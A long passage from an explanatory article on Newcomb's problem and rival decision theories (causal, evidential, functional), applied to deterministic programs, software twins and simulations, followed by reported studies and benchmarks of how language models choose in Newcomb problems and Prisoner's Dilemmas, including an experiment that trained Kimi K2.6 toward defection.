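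Changing the arithmetic is impossible, but accepting impossibilities doesn't by itself favour one-boxing, because the result depends on where the impossibility is placed. On Williamson and Sandgren's impossible-worlds account of counterfactuals, the memory, the processor and the arithmetic could all stay as they are while the program gives output 2 anyway. It would then get $1,001,000.

The program version of Bet is less exotic than Elga's. Suppose a program must report whether its own hardware works, with output 1 for "working" and 2 for "faulty", and its utility is 1 for a correct report and 0 for an incorrect one. Its credence in D is 0.999, and it assigns each output probability 0.5 whether or not D is true. If it holds the stored state fixed and supposes a fault whenever an output would require one, "working" has expected utility 0.4995 and "faulty" has 0.5005, so a diagnostic tool that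 reasoned this way would report faults on working machines.

Elga's second result is that nobody with a credence in D above 1/2 can hold both D and H fixed. This result also applies more strongly here, because for decent hardware that credence should be very close to 1.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares vary what the code computes. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

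Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, though neither affects the other. When two systems compute the same function, they say, the systems' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. A predictor's accurate model of you is like the second calculator. If you suppose that your function returns "both boxes", you should suppose that her model returned the same answer yesterday, unless she made a mistake. FDT therefore gives each choice the same value as EDT does.

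FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion case. The lesion isn't based on a prediction of the agent's choice, so an FDT agent treats her risk of cancer as the same either way, and she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One is to one-box and takes effect before the prediction, and the other is not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first but refuse the second, because the second does nothing for her chances of survival. They conclude that a predictor and a lesion must differ in some way that matters for decisions. But a two-boxer can explain the difference without FDT, since an early commitment causally affects the prediction but not the lesion.

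They also answer Lewis's complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. Newcomb's predictor pays people only according to what she expects them to take, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. A predictor who rewarded people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet would be paying them for how they decide, and her rewards wouldn't make that a good way to choose.

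In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) call FDT a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. They admit that it has new conceptual problems.

The main problem is that an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) has to suppose something mathematically false. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good models of how to do this. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so supposing in this way that 6 + 7 is even would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

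To avoid this, an FDT agent has to give up some truths of arithmetic and keep the rest, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain which to keep. For example, it is unclear whether 16 + 7 would also be even if 6 + 7 were, which matters if another program is adding those numbers. Schwarz has the same worry about whole decision problems. If FDT recommended something different in one problem, it is unclear whether its recommendations in other problems would stay the same.

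Schwarz also points out that the resulting credences probably break the laws of probability. The agent stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that her supposition is false, yet she gives it a probability of 1. FDT then wouldn't be a suppositional theory in Elga's sense, so his proof wouldn't apply to it. This doesn't rescue Two-box, because FDT recommends one box in the constructed example.

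Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses differently, since that is possible. In the constructed example, she would suppose that the memory holds 6 and 8. This gives the same advice as FDT's impossible supposition that the arithmetic is different, because the predictor read the memory. The advice can differ if someone else independently built a second machine that happens to add the same two numbers. Changing the first machine's memory wouldn't affect the second machine's answer, but changing the arithmetic would. FDT needs its impossible supposition for cases like this, where two programs compute the same thing without a common origin.

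Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Schwarz replies that this depends on the environment and on how you measure success. In his case "Procreation", you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would much rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. You end up miserable, although your decision can't affect whether you were born.

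Schwarz suggests that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent could use CDT and make the agent care about others. Such an agent would cooperate in many situations where a selfish CDT agent wouldn't. It would still two-box, but Schwarz thinks Newcomb problems practically never arise in a world like ours. That assumption is reasonable for people but riskier for programs, since anyone with a copy of a program can find out what it will do.

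### Software twins

In Carlsmith's main case against CDT, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, puts it far away and gives you both the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000.

| | Your copy sends | Your copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

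You can't affect what your copy does, and taking the $1,000 leaves you better off whatever it does. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking the money, and you and your copy each end up with $1,000.

Carlsmith thinks not sending the money is "totally crazy". Unless one of the computers malfunctions, you and your copy must do the same thing, so two of the four outcomes can't happen. You can make words appear on your copy's whiteboard by writing them on your own, and in this sense, Carlsmith says, you "control" what your copy does. Nobody here is rewarding irrationality. The argument for sending the money also doesn't depend on an early commitment, because it is as good after the copying as before it.

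FDT leads to the same conclusion, because a single function produces both choices. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, gives this reason for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who know they both follow FDT.

Dweomite, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, objects that Carlsmith doesn't rule out enough outcomes. If the program in fact takes the $1,000, then it is as impossible for both copies to send the money as for only one to send it, because this code with these inputs doesn't send it. "If you had sent it, your copy would have too" and "If you had sent it, your copy would still have taken the $1,000" therefore both start from a contradiction, so you could prove either of them.

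This is a good objection to the claim that you control your copy, but the case against CDT doesn't depend on that claim. Before the program finishes running, it doesn't know what it will do, but it knows that the outputs will match. It can therefore rule out the two unequal outcomes without knowing which of the equal ones its code allows. An evidentialist would send the money for this reason, and so would a follower of Kment, whose theory agrees with EDT when you are certain that the past settles your choice. A defender of CDT has to say that the program should give weight to an outcome in which the copies differ, even though it is certain that they won't.

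### When the predictor has to simulate you

Neal defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work, and argues that CDT gives the right answer for every kind of predictor. A predictor we could build today would sort people into categories and look up how each category tends to choose. In one of Neal's examples, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, reading and diet. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because she has seen the church membership lists or the library records.

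Taking both boxes in this town is evidence that the opaque box is empty, but only because you don't know which shared influences affected both you and the people in her data. Neal thinks anyone who knew all the causal connections would see that two-boxing is right, much as most people already see that smoking is right in the lesion case. Since this is true whatever the connections are, you don't need to know them.

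To make this more persuasive, Neal describes an "impersonal" version in which the predictor puts $1 million in every participant's opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves all the opaque boxes empty. You know that 80% of people would choose the same way, but you don't know which way. If you think you are typical, your own choice is good evidence of what the majority would do, and EDT recommends one box. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

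Two-boxers in the impersonal version don't face the objection that one-boxers end up richer, as they do in the original problem. There, one-boxers leave with more money on average, even if the predictor is right only 80% of the time. A one-boxer could therefore accept Neal's advice about the impersonal version and reject it for the original.

Neal argues that to predict people with an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, the predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond current technology and may be impossible. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulated participant would then be conscious and couldn't tell from its experience that it wasn't the real one, so when you deliberate, you don't know which of the two you are.

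Suppose that you want the real participant to have as much money as possible, whichever one you are. If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so taking one box gains $1,000,000. Let s be your credence that you are the simulation. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000

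This is positive if s is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Neal sets s at 1/2, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. The calculation doesn't depend on the predictor's exact accuracy.

One reply is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The dominance argument assumes you are certain that you can't influence whether the million is in the box, and someone who might be the simulation can't be certain of that. Neal accepts that you could read the conditions of the problem this way, but says there would then be no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor. On either reading, a two-boxer can take one box here without giving up the dominance argument. But she can't use the case to show that CDT gives the popular answer when the predictor can influence the box and you can't.

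The result also depends on whether you would care about the real participant's money if you were the simulation. If you wouldn't, your choice matters to you only if you are real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre. Carlsmith's twins, however, each want money only for themselves, and CDT still recommends against sending the money even if you are unsure which twin you are.

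Neal says little about AI participants, because the standard problem is about people. A predictor could easily get a perfect prediction of a program's choice by running a copy of the program and its artificial surroundings on a faster computer. Neal doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the same as for a human, and adds that we might first have to decide whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one.

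But a program doesn't have to be conscious for the 1/1001 threshold to apply. It only has to be unable to tell from its inputs whether it is running in the real situation or in the predictor's test, and to have a goal that both runs share, such as increasing the balance of a particular bank account.

A near-perfect predictor does not need a simulation if the program is simple. The predictor in the constructed example added two numbers and never ran the program. A programmer can also sometimes prove what a much longer program will return without running it. A program that knew it had been predicted without being run would have almost no reason to think it was the simulation. Under CDT with miracles or faults, it should then take both boxes, even though the predictor is never wrong. So Neal's argument gives some but not all predictable programs a causal reason to one-box.

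### An offer that costs a predictable buyer money

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem always leaves with at least $1,000. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's "Adversarial Offer", a follower of CDT instead pays to be worse off. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

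Whichever box you buy, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so buyers average 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25. Refusing costs nothing. EDT therefore recommends refusing, but CDT recommends buying:

1. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be your credences that she predicted you would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. They add up to 1.
2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that you would buy it, so your credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁.
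3. These two credences add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
4. CDT values buying that box at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 or more, which is better than refusing.

As soon as you pay, you expect the box to be empty and wish you had bought the other one, as in "Death in Damascus".

The seller's predictions can be much less accurate than this. If she predicts correctly 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. You still expect to gain at least 5 cents by buying one of them, but you lose 5.5 cents on average.

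Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. You expect to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying, even though you could keep your money by refusing both offers.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who could commit on Monday to a plan for Tuesday would turn down the cancellation but would not commit to refusing the boxes. The prediction was made on Sunday, so buying a box still looks profitable under CDT. Only a commitment made before Sunday would lead a follower of CDT to refuse the boxes. The agent that rewrites itself on a Wednesday follows the same pattern.

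A human buyer might avoid losing money by tossing a coin, since a seller who can't predict the toss will often leave money in the box the coin picks. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and that a seller who sees the buyer toss one could empty both boxes. A deterministic program can't toss a coin, so a seller who has read its source code can predict its choice perfectly, and the program pays $1 for an empty box every time.

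A causal decision theorist could defend the purchase by arguing that if you were going to refuse, both boxes probably contain $3. Even a box picked at random would then have a 0.875 probability of holding money, so you would be passing up an expected profit of about $1.63. But the program never collects that profit. In practice, the case is also worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the seller makes money and so has a reason to look for customers.

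Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, though they mention a modification that might preserve two-boxing. A buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty on one distribution and box 2 is probably empty on another, so she would buy neither. In Newcomb's problem she would still take both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. But she would no longer maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense.

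Some of the theories that leave out impossible outcomes also avoid the loss. If a program is certain that the seller can't be wrong, Selective CDT excludes the outcomes in which the program buys a box containing money, so the program should refuse to buy. With the 75% seller, however, Selective CDT on the strict analysis excludes nothing and recommends buying. Under Kment's theory, a program that is certain it is deterministic should refuse both sellers.

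### Where to place the decision

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) represents Newcomb's problem with structural equations, like the ones Gallow uses, and adds a variable for the agent's decision theory. The theory influences the act and may also influence the prediction, for instance by affecting eye movements or brain activity that the predictor measures. The act doesn't influence the prediction, because the prediction comes first.

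If you change only the act in this model, two-boxing is always better by $1,000. If you change the theory, the result depends on how much the prediction changes with it. Sjölander takes the standpoint of a policy-maker who wants to know which theory to promote in a whole population. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the probability that she expects it if everyone follows EDT. Assuming that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one, the average advantage of CDT is:

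1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ

So CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does better if it is above.

| How the predictor works | Δ | Better theory to install |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the new code and is never wrong | 1 | EDT, by $999,000 |
| She examines the agent after the change and is right 99% of the time | 0.98 | EDT, by $979,000 |
| She uses only facts that the change doesn't affect | 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |

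A predictor can have an excellent record even if Δ is 0. For example, she might look only at people's education, which strongly influences the theory they follow. If a government then taught everyone EDT, her predictions would stay the same and her accuracy would fall sharply. To choose which theory to install, a programmer therefore needs to know whether the prediction would change with the code, as well as how accurate the predictor has been. For an agent that rewrites itself on Wednesday, Δ is 0 if the predictor makes her prediction on Monday and close to 1 if she makes it on Friday, so CDT recommends a rule that treats Monday's and Friday's predictors differently.

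The best theory to install may also be one that chooses at random. Sjölander shows that this can happen when the expected gain in extra thousands from a small chance of two-boxing exceeds the expected loss from making an empty box more likely. In Neal's example, the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. The best policy there is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

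Treating the choice of theory as the decision is a sensible way to advise a programmer, but it doesn't show that a two-boxer is wrong about the act. She can agree with every row of the table and still evaluate the act separately. However, a deterministic program with the same code and inputs can act differently only if something outside it overrides its output, which in the constructed example is a fault in the execution. Saying that the one-boxing program should have taken both boxes therefore means only that it would have got $1,000 more if it had malfunctioned.

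## What AI systems choose in Newcomb problems

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire any tendency to take one box or two through training. Nobody writes a decision theory into them, so researchers have to run tests to find out which way a model leans. The easiest test is to ask the model about decision theory, but its answers may not match what it does when it has something to win. Neither its answers nor its actions show which choice is rational.

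### What language models say

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about predictors, copies and similar agents. Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the paper on the "Adversarial Offer", wrote most of them, and Emery Cooper checked the answers. The benchmark tests understanding and agreement separately, because someone can know that CDT recommends raising your hand in "Betting on the past" and still think this is terrible advice. It has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, which have no objectively correct answers.

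*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 capability questions right, missing about eight. Random guessing would get 40% right, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If a model this good recommends one box, it probably isn't because it has misunderstood the problem.

Oesterheld and colleagues built a forerunner of the benchmark in 2024 and found that models with better scores on the capability questions were more likely to favour one-boxing, as were models with better scores on general tests. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic later found a similar trend towards EDT when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. The models may just be repeating a view that is common in the text they learned from, which would weaken any argument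 that EDT is right because better reasoners favour it.

Opus 4.7 doesn't always follow EDT. In an online comment, Cooper reviewed 17 attitude questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements. One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion case. Cooper thinks both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, given the tickle defence, but Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining.

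Some of the attitude questions also measure attitudes badly. One example, from the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), is the question of whether an AI assistant must warn a user if it notices that her program will produce an agent that behaves more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. Opus answered "No" all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could also think that the assistant has no duty to warn her.

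An informal test in early 2026 put Newcomb's problem itself to four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven chose one box. The tester then asked whether they would change their minds if the million were only $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT values the options like this:

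- One box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

So EDT and FDT now recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other four stayed with one box, though Gemini became much less confident. Grok took one box even though it had done roughly the same calculation as DeepSeek.

With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, so the four models that stayed with one-boxing weren't necessarily acting on principle. Claude's answer compared $1,001 with $1,000, which makes sense if the predictor never fails. A model may instead have learned to associate the name "Newcomb" with "one box", and we can't tell which explanation is right from one question about a smaller prize.

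The tester also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen declined again, and the other six chose to smoke, all but Kimi with high confidence. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT, but also EDT with the tickle defence. The test was also small. The tester asked about smoking in the same conversations as the earlier questions and used two of the models while logged in to an account that may have stored personal preferences. The models' stated confidence also changed with the wording. These puzzles are famous, so a model can give the usual answers without working anything out.

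### What they do when points are at stake

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models behaved very differently from each other:

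| Model | How often it cooperated as the score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Never at 0%, and always from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then down to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Some of the time at every score |

GPT 5.4 mini often reasoned like a causal decision theorist, treating the other player as a separate agent whose choice it couldn't affect. Other models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them and worked out the expected payoff, which is roughly evidential decision theory (EDT). The cooperation doesn't seem to come from kindness, because getting the best result for oneself was an important consideration in every model's written reasoning, and the players' total welfare hardly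 came up.

The models' behaviour isn't reliably EDT either. Kundu and colleagues also told models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence about what the other player will do, so an evidentialist should ignore it and defect. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the score was noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. In the main experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

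Claude Haiku's odd pattern also disappeared when the researchers said which test the score came from. Its cooperation then rose steadily with the score, almost regardless of which test they named. If a detail that should be irrelevant changes a model's behaviour this much, it is hard to say that the model has a decision theory.

The size of the payoffs can also matter. *More at Stake* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes what language models do in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, as does changing the language of the prompt. Such scaling shouldn't affect an expected utility maximiser, because it doesn't change how the options compare. When no payoff was above 1, all five models studied cooperated more after an instruction to be selfish than after an instruction to be cooperative. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after the instruction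 to be cooperative.

### How predictable they are

A predictor doesn't need a model to be consistent by philosophical standards, as long as she can learn its habits. Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in game-theoretic scenarios for *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They then tried to forecast what a model would do in new scenarios from its behaviour in only five to ten others.

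Their forecasts had an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. R² compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average. It is 0 if she does no better than that and 1 if she makes no errors. At 0.51 her typical error is about 30% smaller than it would be if she always guessed the average, and at 0.70 it is about 45% smaller. This is useful for a company that wants to know how its agent will behave, but it is a long way from Newcomb's predictor. (An R² of 0.51 doesn't mean that she is right 51% of the time.)

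Models from different companies react differently, and some responded in opposite ways to identical instructions about being rational. More consistently, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other player's choices were correlated with theirs. They apparently respond to how closely the choices are expected to match rather than to whether the other player is a copy of themselves.

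A predictor who has a copy of the model can do much better than these forecasts by running it on the same prompt. But language models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution. If she runs the model a thousand times and it takes one box in 900 of those runs, she knows that it one-boxes about 90% of the time. Unless she can also reproduce the random draws, she still doesn't know what it will do this time. She is predicting the model's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action, rather than the action itself.

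### Why a learner can end up taking both boxes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what happens when the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on its action. The paper covers value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate.

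In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. If the learner takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. The average rewards are:

- Taking one box: 10q
- Taking both boxes: 10q + 5
- Following the policy: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10 a round. Suppose the learner currently does so 90% of the time. One-boxing has earned it 9 on average and two-boxing 14, so it starts to two-box more often. The predictor then leaves the box empty more often, and both averages fall, but two-boxing stays 5 ahead. If the learner's policy settles, it settles on always taking both boxes, which earns 5 a round. The learner gets there by trial and error, without any knowledge of what causes what.

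Bell and colleagues proved more generally that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions that look best, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if all its actions are optimal given that the agent follows it. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, but a learner that stops exploring too early could still get stuck on one-boxing because it never finds out what two-boxing pays.

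Some learners never settle on a policy in "Death in Damascus", where the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A common type of learner chooses the city it currently rates highest, except for occasional random exploration. It therefore can't hold a 50–50 policy, and the city it rates highest keeps changing.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor tracks. If she predicts each action with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't evade her by randomising, the problem is an ordinary learning problem. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual prizes, one-boxing pays far more on average, so the same kind of learner should learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who tracks the policy is more realistic for AI, since a program's actions can look random while its source code reveals their probabilities.

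### Training Kimi to defect

The theorem doesn't cover the methods developers usually use to train language models, but something similar can happen with them. In an experiment reported in August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against another run of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points (10 in some versions) and the cooperator lost 1. The 32 prompts disguised the game, for example as two market stalls setting prices, and never used words like "prisoner" or "defect".

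At each step the researchers sampled 16 answers to a prompt and scored each answer by how it would do on average against the others. They then reinforced answers that beat the group's average and discouraged those that fell below it. Suppose that 90% of the answers in a large group cooperate:

- A cooperator scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.
- A defector scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.
- The group's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9.

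So training favours defection whatever the proportion of cooperators. The researchers stopped training after 70 steps, when it had converged. A group scores 0 if everyone defects, but would score 1 if everyone cooperated.

The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. Asked a thousand times which theory was correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor. Kimi still got just under 90% of the capability questions right, so it hadn't stopped understanding the subject.

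The shift did not extend to every related question. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi answered no every time, both before and after training. An early run produced some rude remarks about the forum's users, but later checks found no general hostility towards them.

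Companies are unlikely to train their models on games that copy the twin Prisoner's Dilemma so exactly, and the researchers don't know how large the effect would be in more ordinary training with several agents. Still, the experiment makes it harder to treat a model's views on decision theory as the conclusions a good reasoner would reach. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 answers, and that agreement could also be a result of training.

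Defecting in these games isn't always a mistake even by EDT's standards. Two runs of a model share the same probability of cooperating, but each run draws its own answer. If Kimi knew that probability exactly, its own choice would tell it nothing more about its twin's, and EDT would recommend defecting. Suppose instead that it has no idea what the probability is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its expectation that the twin cooperates is then 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects:

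- Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3
- Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

EDT also recommends defecting here. It recommends cooperating only if the two answers are more closely linked, as they are in Carlsmith's case of deterministic software twins.

### An agent that chooses a policy

An agent can avoid the trap that Bell and colleagues found by evaluating whole policies instead of single actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assign a probability to every possibility, and it picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case it considers possible.

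The agent faced a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10α dollars and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent took only the opaque box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

This is less of an advance on the 2021 result than it may look, because the agent didn't learn anything in the test. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to compare the policies. The infra-Bayesian part of the design made no difference, because nothing was left uncertain and the worst case was therefore the only case. They say that the agent one-boxes for the correct reason, whereas EDT gets the causal structure wrong. But EDT gives the same two averages,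 10α and 11 − 10α, and a two-boxer would reply that the agent has found the best policy to have had when the predictor made its prediction, and that she never disputed which policy that was.
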